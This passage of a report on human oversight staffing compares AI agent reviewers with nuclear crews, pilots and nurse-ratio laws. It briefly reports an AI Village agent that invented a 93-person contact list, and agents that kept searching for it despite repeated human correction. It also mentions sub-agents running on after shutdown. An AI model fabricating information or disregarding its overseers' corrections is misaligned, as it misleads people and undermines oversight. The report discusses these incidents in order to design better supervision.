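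In the earlier example, five people had 240 minutes of review to do in an hour. If the company limited each person to 40 minutes, they could do only 200 minutes of review. The company would have to add a sixth reviewer, pause about a sixth of the work that needs review or, if the peak was temporary, let requests wait longer.

The limit of 40 minutes an hour would be arbitrary unless the company knew how workload affected reviewers' ability to catch errors. The company can measure this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes hidden among the approvals, as long as approving one does not trigger the action. It can also replay past cases and compare what reviewers decide at their normal pace with answers that someone worked out beforehand with plenty of time and information. If reviewers catch fewer errors when the load rises from 30 minutes an hour to 40, the limit should probably be nearer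 30.

Such tests need more data than a company might expect. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. At two seeded errors a day, collecting those 20 results would take two working weeks. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% reliably, a company would need about 200 results before a change in workload and another 200 after it. A team of ten could provide each set in two weeks if the company pooled their results, but pooling would hide a single weak reviewer.

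A company that wanted a good score could seed obvious errors, such as a payment with three extra zeros. A regulator that relied on these tests would need to see the seeded errors or supply some of its own.

Sometimes supervisors notice an error but cannot correct it. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Four agents then spent four days searching for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. More observers would probably not have helped. The Australian guidance recommends that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions.

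Stopping a software agent is usually safer than stopping a car in traffic, but the work may continue. Sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after the agent that created them has shut down. The guidance recommends that a shutdown order pass to every sub-agent, that agents expire after a set time, and that companies cap the number running at once. Such a cap would limit how fast work could reach reviewers, even though the number of agents is a poor basis for a staffing ratio.

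Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents has similar aims. According to Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*, it calls for human approval at sensitive steps and for measures to keep that approval effective despite automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The newspaper describes human oversight as mandatory, though the document is a model framework, not a statute. The Australian guidance goes further on keeping approval effective, because seeded errors and load limits let a company check whether it still is.

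Singapore puts more weight on limiting what agents can do. Organisations should give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and must be able to take a faulty agent offline. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. Each restriction removes a kind of action that someone would otherwise have to review, so a company can reduce the number of supervisors it needs without shortening each review.

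## Simulator tests of crew size in control rooms and cockpits

Nuclear and aviation researchers run tests on whole crews that are similar to seeded-error tests of a single reviewer. They stage an emergency in a simulator, remove one or more crew members, and record what the others fail to do. Because the researchers choose both the emergency and the crew size, they can avoid a problem with operating records, where small crews may have had easier work. But simulator time is expensive, and a study may have only a handful of crews.

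### How American reactors get their crew sizes

The NRC's 1983 rule, section 50.54(m) of its regulations, sets the number of licensed operators on each shift based on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms the site has. A site with one running reactor needs four. The NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the rule counts only licensed operators. Other regulations cover the fire brigade and emergency response staff, so a site with exactly four licensed operators could be short of people if a fire broke out during a reactor accident.

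A company that wants fewer operators than the rule requires can ask for an exemption under NUREG-1791, the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*. It must show that the public would be about as safe as with the required number. The company analyses the operators' tasks, looks for the conditions that would give them the most work, and tests the proposed crew in a simulator. The NRC has a separate method for finding those conditions, because a crew that can handle an ordinary fault may still fail in a severe one.

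Suppose a crew must do 24 minutes of work in the first ten minutes of an accident. Two people have only 20 minutes between them. Three have 30 and would be busy 80% of the time, provided they can divide the work evenly. But if 12 minutes of the work can be done only by the supervisor, the crew will miss the deadline however many people it has. A simulator test would reveal this problem, which adding up the total workload would miss.

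### Four operators, three or two

In the 1990s, some designers of new reactors expected their plants to need smaller crews because passive safety systems would keep the reactor cool with little or no action by operators. None of these plants existed yet, so *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) tested crew sizes in simulators.

Eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland took part. Four used Loviisa's training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. The other four used a laboratory in Halden, Norway, that simulated an advanced plant, with a compact control room and more automation. Half the crews in each plant had the normal four members. The smaller crews had three members in the conventional plant and two in the advanced one, so only two crews tested each combination of plant and crew size.

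Every crew faced five accidents, each lasting one to two and a half hours. Three, such as a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators, had clear symptoms and a procedure to follow. The other two were harder to diagnose. In one, a coolant leak damaged the instruments that would have helped operators find it. The researchers froze the simulator several times during each accident so the operators could rate their workload and answer questions about what the plant was doing.

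| | Conventional, four people | Conventional, three people | Advanced, four people | Advanced, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers' rating of the crew | High | Clearly the lowest | High | Slightly the highest |
| Awareness of the plant's state | High | Low | Low | High |
| Workload during the accident | Lowest | Higher at first | High | High |

Large and small crews did the most important tasks about equally well. The small crews did worse at cooling the plant down and stabilising it, which usually came after an hour or more of hard work. Hallbert and colleagues think the small crews dropped tasks that did not seem critical. A half-hour test would not have shown this difference.

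Most of the extra work in a small crew fell on the supervisor. In the two-person crews, the supervisor also operated the controls and had a higher workload than anyone else in the study. These supervisors said they worried about working effectively under such stress. But even in four-person crews, operators in the advanced plant reported more work than those in the conventional plant, and they still performed better. Some of the extra effort probably came from using unfamiliar screens after two and a half days of training. A high workload score is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that a crew is too small.

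Hallbert and colleagues conclude that large crews did better in the conventional plant and small crews did better in the advanced one, so crew size should depend on the plant's design. The evidence for small crews in the advanced plant is weaker than this suggests. It comes mainly from the awareness questions and from the ratings of observers, who could see how many people were in the room. Larger crews did better at cooling down and stabilising the plant, and this advantage did not differ significantly between the two plants.

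With two crews per combination, one unusually good crew could have produced much of the pattern. The researchers also counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it up to 20% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. This is sensible when missing a real danger is as bad as raising a false alarm, but it produces more false findings, especially across the dozens of comparisons the study made. When testing the observers' ratings, the researchers appear to have treated nearly 120 ratings (three observers, five accidents, eight crews) as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than a sample of eight crews warrants.

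Even if the pattern is real, the study cannot show which feature of the advanced plant allowed two people to run it. Its steam generators, for example, took about twice as long to dry out after a loss of water, and the extra time may have helped as much as the better screens did.

### Twelve reactors in one control room

In 2015 the American company NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run up to 12 small reactors, which it calls modules, from one control room. The staffing table in the 1983 rule covers at most two reactors per control room. Another clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so NuScale's plant would have needed up to 12.

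NuScale tested its six-person crew in August 2016. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews went through each of three scenarios, which were chosen for their heavy workload, potential to affect safety and risk. Licensed operators and human-factors engineers watched the crews, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of testing. To pass, a crew had to perform its tasks acceptably, keep its workload within set limits and stay adequately aware of the plant's condition. The NRC accepted the proposed six-person crew.

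NuScale's 2020 plan then halved the number to one operator and two senior operators, whether the plant had one module or 12. It also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC has required since 1980 to help crews diagnose accidents. The NRC told its commissioners that NuScale justified these changes by arguing that its plant relied less on operators' actions, its control room had better displays, and senior operators were now better trained.

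A second round of tests, on a simulator of a 12-module plant, included accidents worse than those the plant was designed for and events that affected several modules at once. NRC staff audited the work, sent NuScale 15 questions and approved the plan in May 2021, according to the evaluation that NuScale (2021) published. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards also judged three people adequate for safe operation.

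The NRC accepted four reactors per licensed operator, while China allows a remote safety officer to supervise at most three taxis. The lower limit for taxis does not mean that they are harder to supervise than reactors. A reactor that can cool itself may give its crew hours to act, but a remote officer must respond within minutes if a taxi is blocking an ambulance.

The 2016 test had only six runs, with two crews each running three scenarios. If the runs were independent, a crew size that fails in one out of ten such emergencies would still pass all six 53% of the time. Counting passes and failures is therefore not enough to validate a crew size. Workload and awareness scores help because they can show that a crew came close to failing.

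Outsiders cannot check all the evidence that three people are enough, so they have to trust NuScale and the NRC. NuScale asked the NRC to withhold the full version of its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) as proprietary and submitted an edited version for the public.

The approval also came before anyone had built a NuScale plant. An owner who wants to use the three-person crew must still apply for an exemption, and the advisory committee left several questions open until then.

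### A crew size for each new plant

Under Part 53, the newer American rules for reactors, companies can propose their own crew size without an exemption. According to the eCFR, those that do must describe which jobs people will do and which will be automated in normal running, emergencies and maintenance. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* separates plants that depend on operators' actions to limit an accident from those that can limit one without them. Plants that depend on operators must have senior operators to supervise the rest. At both kinds of plant, operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from where they work.

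Part 53 no longer requires a dedicated technical advisor. Instead, the applicant must explain how the crew will get engineering help at any time if they face a situation that procedures and training do not cover. This matters most for a small crew, which may have nobody free to work out what has gone wrong.

The approved crew size then stays in force until the plant has closed permanently and removed its fuel.

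### Staffing checks in chemical plants

Britain has no fixed crew size for chemical plants. In 2001 its safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a method for checking whether a control room has enough people. Assessors start with specific accidents, such as a runaway reaction, and work through yes-or-no questions about whether the staff could detect, diagnose and stop each one in time. They ask whether a skilled operator is always watching the process, whether helpers could arrive soon enough, and whether phone calls would interrupt the recovery. The second part grades the company on matters such as fatigue, training and how it handles changes.

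The method tests whether a plant's staffing can cope with an emergency, and does not calculate a number of staff. Suppose a lone operator has six minutes to stop a runaway reaction, and must spend four of them walking to a valve while nobody watches the control panel. The plant fails the assessment even if that operator is idle for 90% of an ordinary shift, so low utilisation does not show that staffing is adequate. The company could pass by either hiring a second operator or fitting a valve that works from the control room.

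Alarm rates are a cruder measure, but a computer can record them continuously. Guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, is that an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator during normal operation. After a serious upset, one operator can probably manage about ten alarms in the first ten minutes. Engineers call a much faster burst an alarm flood.

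Suppose each alarm takes one minute to understand and deal with.

| | Alarms in ten minutes | Work they create | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 | 1 minute | 1, busy 10% of the time |
| Limit after an upset | 10 | 10 minutes | 1, busy all the time |
| Alarm flood | 100 | 100 minutes | 10 |

No company will keep ten operators at the panel for an alarm flood that may come once a year. If 100 alarms arrived in ten minutes, a lone operator who spent five seconds silencing each one would use up more than eight of those minutes without dealing with any of them. A second operator would help only a little. If all 100 alarms came from one failed pump, software that grouped them into eight useful messages would help far more, because one person could then keep up.

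The flood would be hard to see in the daily average, because it would raise the total from 144 alarms on a normal day to 243, or about one every six minutes. A rule that used alarm rates to set staffing would therefore need a separate limit for the worst ten minutes. It would also have to stop companies from meeting that limit by switching off alarms that operators need, much as a robotaxi company could reduce its recorded workload by making its cars request help less often.

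### One pilot at the controls

Airliners in Europe must have two pilots. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. They have also proposed letting a single pilot fly the whole way.

EASA commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) summarise the findings on the first proposal in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The project reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in airliner simulators, one on fatigue, boredom and waking up and the other on normal flight and equipment failures. In the proposed procedure, the resting pilot was away from the controls for two and a half hours, including time to wake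 up fully and hear a briefing.

| Hazard | Two pilots at the controls | One pilot at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| The flying pilot becomes ill | In an earlier simulator study, a colleague noticed subtle signs after 90 seconds on average | No available device detects every kind of illness or impairment |
| The flying pilot makes a mistake | The other pilot can catch it | The pilot has to check their own work |
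| A serious failure | Both pilots can act at once | The second pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| The cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Both pilots are awake | The sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake and put on a mask |
| The flying pilot needs the toilet | The other pilot takes over | The pilot has to stay strapped in or wake the other one |

Fatigue was a problem even without an emergency. In the experiment on fatigue, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. If a member of the cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who lost consciousness at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Someone who looks in briefly may also miss a pilot who is awake but confused, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

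In the experiment on failures, a pilot flying alone during a simulated medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. A lone pilot, like an air traffic controller working alone at night, has nobody nearby to notice such a mistake. Pilots who expected the emergency to get worse and woke their colleague early had less work than those who waited.

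Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a full crew. Under the test procedure, that pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions until fully alert, but most participants found this hard to follow, and some called a fixed waiting time artificial. A captain is unlikely to stay out of decisions for half an hour during an emergency. Crews also said they had trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest. Under a rule based on the number of pilots on board, the crew would count as two throughout, even while only one was fit to make decisions.

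More encouragingly for the manufacturers, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a rest period. However, the experiment on fatigue and waking had few participants. The resting pilot had also returned to the cockpit before the fire began, so the result does not show how a crew would manage if the fire itself woke that pilot.

The manufacturers can also point out that European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Their proposal would prolong an existing risk, and the pilot who rests might be more alert for the landing. The researchers could not determine whether pilots would be less tired.

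Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two, mainly because of undetected illness, missing cross-checks and slow waking. They did not show that it would cause more accidents. The manufacturers promised new systems to detect illness and support the lone pilot but did not say how these would work, so the researchers could not judge them.

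EASA reached the same conclusion about single-pilot flights, using present cockpits as its reference. It wants more research and new technology before going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030.

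NuScale won approval for its smaller crew partly because it had a specific control room to test. It also had a better fallback than an aircraft does, because its reactors can shut down and cool themselves while the crew works out what to do. An aircraft with a sick pilot must keep flying until a person or an automated system lands it.

### Surprises, rehearsed crews and later changes

A crew can pass every test and still be too small for an emergency that nobody thought to include. All five accidents in the Halden study were ones that designers already plan for. NuScale tested more severe events, but only ones that someone had thought of. The size of an emergency can matter as much as its type. Staff would probably have passed a test based on the first few traffic lights that went dark in the San Francisco blackout, but five hours later the queue for help became unmanageable.

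Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong. The Halden operators knew the purpose of the study, and every session began with a routine task followed by a fault. Hallbert and colleagues cite earlier research showing that performance suffers most when workload jumps from low to high. A real operator might face that jump at four in the morning after months without a fault. The European fatigue experiment was closer to these conditions because it left a pilot alone for hours, and it found boredom and drowsiness that a short, busy test would have missed. Unannounced drills during ordinary night shifts would be even more realistic, and a remote operations centre could run them with simulated requests for help.

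The system may change after the regulator has approved the crew. The NRC accepted the process for designing the control room of a later NuScale plant, the US460, before the design was complete, and will rely on inspections to confirm that operators can keep the plant safe. Driverless cars would need such checks much more often, because a software update can change how many requests the cars make and how hard each one is to answer. A regulator that approved a staffing level for robotaxis would have to decide which updates require a new test, since the company would always be testing if every update required one, and the approval would soon be out of date if none did.

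## Laws that fix nurse numbers in hospitals and nursing homes

A simulator can show that a small crew misses tasks, but not how many more people die when real crews are small. Hospitals offer better evidence of this because they record deaths and treat hundreds of thousands of patients a year, and because several governments have ordered them to provide more nurses by a fixed date.

### Why a change in the law is useful evidence

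Hospitals with more nurses per patient tend to have fewer deaths. Two American studies from 2002, one of 168 hospitals and the other of 799, found this pattern among patients who developed complications. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) explains how the pattern could mislead. Hospitals that employ many nurses probably also have better equipment and managers, which makes nurses look more useful than they are, but hospitals also put more nurses where patients are sickest, which has the opposite effect. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, but hospital databases don't record how good the managers are.

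A change in the law avoids much of this problem because researchers can compare hospitals that had to add nurses with those that already had enough. Suppose the death rate falls from 17% to 14% in the first group and from 16% to 14% in the second. The second group's two-point fall presumably came from better drugs or other improvements that reached every hospital, so only the extra point in the first group can be due to the law.

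This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law. If the government had also bought new monitors for the hospitals that had to hire nurses, the estimated benefit of the added nurses would wrongly include the benefit of the monitors.

Surges in admissions are another way to test the effect of staffing, because they can give each nurse more patients without a change in hospital policy. Cook and colleagues describe an earlier study that found slightly higher death rates during surges, though the effect was often too small to distinguish from chance. The study's researchers did not know how hospitals had responded. If managers called in nurses for overtime, the number of patients per nurse may hardly have changed.

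### California's worst-staffed hospitals

In 1999, California passed a law requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, and the ratios took effect in January 2004. On ordinary medical and surgical wards, the limit is five patients per nurse. Enforcement was weak at first, since the state could demand a plan to correct a violation but could not fine the hospital.

Cook and colleagues grouped 294 hospitals by how many patients each nurse had before the law, then compared 2000–2002 with 2005–2006. The last column shows how many patients with a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, died. Researchers call this failure to rescue, because prompt treatment can often save these patients.

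| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The worst-staffed hospitals reduced the number of patients per nurse by a third. Their staffing had been getting worse until 2002, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the change. The law therefore affected how many nurses were on duty, even without fines.

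Other legal minimums have had less effect. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, which is low by international standards, yet only 63% of its larger hospitals met the requirement in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

### Why two studies of California disagree about deaths

Failure to rescue fell in all four groups, but least in the hospitals that added the most nurses. Their rate dropped by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points in the best-staffed group, which added none. The difference could be due to chance, but these figures don't show that the extra nurses saved lives.

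For their main estimate, Cook and colleagues used only the part of each hospital's staffing change predicted by the hospital's distance from the legal limit in 2000. This excludes changes hospitals made for their own reasons, such as having sicker patients. The estimated effect of one more patient per nurse was almost exactly zero.

The margin of error is wide, however, and the study would probably have missed a change in failure to rescue of about one percentage point, in either direction, for each extra patient per nurse. In a simple comparison of well and poorly staffed hospitals in the same data, Cook and colleagues found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with a rise of 0.3 points. The study could have missed an effect of that size from the law. A later version of the paper, *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, concludes only that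 better staffing did not appear to bring relative improvements in "measured patient safety".

Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*. They surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006, when only California set ratios by law. On medical and surgical wards, nurses averaged 4.8 patients each in California, compared with 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania.

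The researchers then looked at deaths among 1.1 million surgical patients in 444 hospitals. For each extra patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days were 13% higher in California, 10% higher in New Jersey and 6% higher in Pennsylvania. They calculated that with California's average staffing, New Jersey would have had 222 fewer surgical deaths (13.9%) and Pennsylvania 264 fewer (10.6%).

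These estimates come from comparing hospitals within each state, and do not show that deaths fell in California after the law. Aiken and colleagues had no data from before 2004 and acknowledge that they cannot prove causation. Just under 1% of surgical patients died in each of the three states, before adjusting for how ill the patients were, even though nurses in California had lighter workloads. If well-staffed hospitals are also better in other ways, hiring more nurses in New Jersey would not prevent all 222 deaths.

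The two studies' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. Cook and colleagues' margin of error includes an increase in failure to rescue of up to about 6% for each extra patient per nurse. Aiken and colleagues estimate increases of 6% in Pennsylvania, 10% in New Jersey and 15% in California. The comparison is rough because the teams studied different patients and used different definitions. Still, a small benefit from extra nurses would fit both studies, though one as large as Aiken and colleagues' California estimate would not fit Cook and colleagues' results.

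Cook and colleagues suggest instead that nurses may save more lives in hospitals that also have good equipment and management. If so, a well-run hospital would be right to employ more nurses, but a badly run one that hired them only to obey the law would gain much less. Their study is the better guide to the effects of a ratio imposed by a regulator.

### When better care produces worse figures

Cook and colleagues also tried to use bedsores as an outcome, because nurses can prevent them by turning patients who cannot move. Before the law, hospitals with more nurses reported fewer bedsores. By 2005–2006 the pattern had reversed. In the best-staffed group, the reported rate rose from 2.2% in 2000 to 3.2% in 2006, even though staffing barely changed and fewer patients with complications died.

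Care had probably not worsened. Lawsuits and planned changes to Medicare payments had drawn attention to bedsores, and nurses on well-run wards may have become more careful about recording them. Most patients with bedsores already had them on arrival, so the records depended heavily on who looked and what they wrote down. Cook and colleagues stopped using the measure.

Regulators of autonomous systems could easily mistake a rise in reported incidents for a drop in safety. If a robotaxi company doubled its remote staff, the new staff might report near misses that nobody noticed before, making the company look more dangerous. Deaths and collisions are harder to miss but much rarer than near misses.

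### Whether the minimum became a target

California's best-staffed hospitals kept their staffing nearly unchanged, although the law allowed them to give each nurse five patients. They averaged 3.44 patients per nurse before the law and 3.45 afterwards. The group with four to five patients per nurse, which also already complied, improved to 3.90.

The best-staffed group's average rose to 4.05 patients per nurse in 2004, the year the ratios took effect, and fell back to 3.50 in 2005. A few hospitals may have tried heavier workloads and then abandoned them, but the 2004 average is the least precise, so the rise may not be real.

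This is good evidence that staffing doesn't generally fall to the required minimum, though conditions in California may have helped. Its hospitals must add nurses beyond the ratios when patients need them, and they compete for nurses who can leave if the work becomes too hard. A robotaxi company under pressure to cut the cost of each trip might behave differently, particularly if its remote staff were easy to replace. The study also followed hospitals for only three years after the ratios took effect.

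### Who did the work

A hospital can meet a ratio by hiring cheaper nurses. California allows licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, to count towards the ratio on many wards, and critics of the law expected hospitals to use more of them. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 15% of California's nurses reported that the use of vocational nurses had increased, while 25% reported that it had decreased. In Cook and colleagues' data, registered nurses' share of nursing hours rose in three of the four groups and stayed almost the same in the worst-staffed one (86.2% before, 85.9% after).

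Hospitals seem to have cut staff whom the ratio did not count. A third of the nurses reported less use of unlicensed care staff, and 27% reported less support from staff such as housekeepers and ward clerks. If a ward gains a nurse and loses an assistant, the nurse may spend part of the shift making beds or answering the telephone. This could explain why the extra nurses had so little measurable effect on deaths. But Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the reductions had added to nurses' workloads, and 73% of nurses in California called their workload reasonable, compared with about 60% in the other two states.

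*The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) confirms that staffing on medical and surgical wards rose substantially, but finds no rise in the total number of registered nurses in California's hospitals or in the hours they worked. Hospitals may have moved nurses to these wards from work that the ratio did not cover. The surveys used for these totals could also have missed a modest increase.

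Remote operations centres could meet a ratio in the same way. A company that had to add ten safety officers could take them from its hotline for police and firefighters or from the crews who retrieve stranded cars, the jobs where extra people would have helped most in the San Francisco blackout.

### Queensland's before-and-after comparison

On 1 July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland introduced nurse-to-patient ratios at 27 public hospitals. Medical and surgical wards there may average no more than four patients per nurse during the day and seven at night. Before that, nurses had three patients each at some of the state's hospitals and ten at others, according to *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs*, an account by QUT, one of the universities behind the research.

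The researchers compared these 27 hospitals with 28 that did not have to follow the ratios. They used hospital records and death registrations for 231,902 patients before the law and 257,253 in 2018, and surveyed nurses about their workloads. They published their results in The Lancet, and Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021) summarise them in *RN4CAST Australia*.

| | 27 hospitals with ratios | 28 comparison hospitals |
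|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | Fell by nearly one | No change |
| Odds of death within 30 days | Fell by 11% | Rose by 7%, which could be chance |
| Odds of readmission | No change | Rose by 6% |
| Length of stay | Fell, by about 5% more than in the comparison group | Fell |

The researchers estimate that the policy prevented 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. Fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. A hospital recovers that money only if it closes the empty beds or uses them for other patients, so part of the saving may not be realised.

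Queensland provides the strongest evidence here that a staffing law can save lives, because the researchers measured staffing and deaths before and after the change, both in hospitals with ratios and in a comparison group. The odds of death fell by about 17% in the hospitals with ratios, relative to the comparison group. The researchers also estimated the effect of staffing itself, and found that one fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds by 7%. Workloads fell by nearly one patient per nurse, so better staffing appears to explain less than half of the difference in deaths.

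Some of the rest may be chance, or other changes at hospitals that the government had singled out for attention. The survey could also have understated the effect of staffing on deaths, because errors in measuring workload tend to hide that effect. Only 32% of nurses responded before the law and 27% afterwards, and some hospitals had too few responses for a reliable figure. With data from only one period before the law, the comparison also cannot show whether the two groups of hospitals were already diverging.

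The 7% estimate is also imprecise, with a range of 1% to 14%. Since 7% is close to the largest effect that Cook and colleagues' results allow, a benefit of a few per cent for each patient taken off a nurse's workload would be consistent with the results from both California and Queensland.

### A limit that Massachusetts hospitals already met

In 2014 Massachusetts passed a law for intensive care units that combines a fixed limit with an assessment of need. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 231* limits each nurse to one patient or two, depending on how stable the patients are. The unit's nurses decide which limit applies with the help of a scoring tool, and a manager settles any disagreement.

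*Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide Intensive Care Unit Nurse Staffing* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals in Massachusetts with hospitals in other states before and after the March 2016 compliance deadline. The staffing data came from six academic intensive care units in Massachusetts and 114 elsewhere, according to the Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research firm. The number of patients per nurse in Massachusetts fell from 1.38 to 1.28, but staffing in other states changed similarly. Deaths and complications in Massachusetts did not improve relative to those states.

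An average of 1.38 patients per nurse is far below the limit of two. At that average, a full 20-bed unit already had between 14 and 15 nurses, when the limit required only ten. Some nurses may occasionally have had three patients, which an average would not show, but the fixed limit can have required very little change at these hospitals.

The assessment had more room to make a difference. If every nurse in that unit had either one patient or two, about nine patients had their own nurse before the law and about 11 did afterwards. That equals one extra nurse per shift, the figure in Medical Xpress's (2018) report of the study. Units without the law made a similar change, so the scoring tool may not have been the cause.

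The Massachusetts study suggests that a ratio has no effect where every unit already has more nurses than it requires. The study is weaker evidence that ratios do not work in general, though it is sometimes used that way. It cannot show what happens to patients when intensive care is thinly staffed, because none of the average staffing levels it compared were close to thin. It also covered six units in teaching hospitals, so it reveals little about smaller hospitals, where the limit might have required more change.

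### Staffing by patients' needs

Queensland also combines fixed minimum ratios with a planning tool that hospitals already used to match nurses to the expected workload. The researchers therefore tested the effect of adding a fixed minimum to a workload-based system, and deaths fell. Before the ratios, half of the nurses on these wards said there were not enough staff to get the work done, so the planning tool had not been enough by itself. It may have misjudged how many nurses were needed, or hospitals may have known the number and not provided it.

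*Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a review of the research, concludes that hospitals with a legal minimum for nurse staffing must still identify patients who need more than that minimum, and that the best way to do so remains unsettled.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia, Spain. On average, patients needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day, and the hospitals had 2.6 hours available for each. Patients whose wards provided more than 90% of the required hours were 59% less likely to die than the others.

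That difference is far too large for nurse staffing alone to explain, given that one fewer patient per nurse in Queensland reduced the odds of death by about 7%. The study's measure of coverage may help explain it. Coverage is available hours divided by required hours, so it falls when sicker patients arrive and staffing stays the same. Sicker patients are also more likely to die, so unless the researchers fully adjusted for how sick patients were, low coverage would be associated with more deaths even if extra nurses made no difference.

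Records of robotaxi supervisors would have the same problem, because difficult conditions can cause both more requests and more accidents.

Japan pays hospitals more for wards with more nurses per patient, which gives them a reason to exceed the minimum. In 2006 it added a higher rate for wards with no more than seven patients per nurse. The change increased the number of nurses and shortened hospital stays, according to *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules*.

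Japan also began counting the nurses on each shift instead of the nurses employed. The previous top standard of two patients per employed nurse had meant about ten patients per nurse on duty.

### Hours of care in nursing homes

Minimums for nursing homes usually count hours of care, which makes it easier to replace nurses with less skilled staff. At California's level of 3.5 hours per patient per day, a home with 100 patients must provide 350 hours a day. If nurses provide 80 of those and care assistants provide 270, the home could replace 20 nurse hours with 20 assistant hours and still meet the minimum, despite losing a quarter of its nursing. A separate minimum for nurses would prevent this, but a home could then cut its cooks and cleaners and have care staff do the cooking and cleaning.

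In 2024, the US federal government adopted a national minimum for nursing homes of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, with separate minimums for registered nurses and nurse aides. The rule's staffing minimums never took effect. A federal court in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, Congress barred the government from enforcing them until 2034, and the government repealed them in December 2025. Researchers therefore lost the chance to compare homes that would have had to hire with homes that already had enough staff.

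### What carries over to AI supervisors

Besides watching patients, nurses wash them, turn them, give them medicines and help them walk. An extra nurse gets more of this work done, which could prevent deaths even if nobody got better at noticing problems. Most remote officers have no equivalent work, because a robotaxi drives itself between calls.

Each patient also takes up a large share of a nurse's time. A nurse with five patients has an average of 12 minutes an hour for each, and a nurse with four has 15. An officer supervising three cars that need a few seconds of help per shift gains almost nothing from having one fewer car. The hospital evidence applies best to supervisors who are already busy, such as reviewers with a long queue of an agent's proposed actions.

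Noticing trouble is the part of nursing closest to supervision, and nurses say it suffers when they have too many patients. In Aiken and colleagues' three-state survey, 33% of nurses in California said their workload caused them to miss changes in patients' conditions, compared with 41% in New Jersey and 37% in Pennsylvania. These are nurses' own impressions, and a third of California's nurses still reported the problem with the state's ratios in force. Missed changes should also affect failure-to-rescue rates, but Cook and colleagues found no clear improvement in those rates from the law.

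The evaluations also show that a regulator would need a lot of data. The Queensland researchers had records for nearly half a million patients and could only just distinguish the effect of staffing on deaths from chance. Serious injuries are far rarer on a taxi ride than deaths are in a hospital, so comparing injuries under ratios of one to three and one to six could take years. Late answers and blocked junctions happen more often and would give a result sooner, if companies recorded them the same way before and after the change.

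A government could make that comparison possible by copying Queensland and introducing a ratio in only some cities at first. It would need to measure staffing, requests and late answers in both groups of cities for several months beforehand. Ideally, it would choose the cities at random. China set its ratio for the whole country at once, which left no comparison group unless local authorities set different limits.

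## Hospital records of anaesthetists supervising several operating rooms

Supervising anaesthesia is more like supervising AI systems than ward nursing is. In many American hospitals, a nurse anaesthetist stays with each patient throughout the operation, while an anaesthetist, a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia, oversees several operating rooms at once. The nurses work alone most of the time, but they need the doctor in emergencies and at a few critical moments, mainly when the patient goes to sleep or wakes up. The doctor has to be free when a nurse needs help, as a remote officer does when a robotaxi sends a request.

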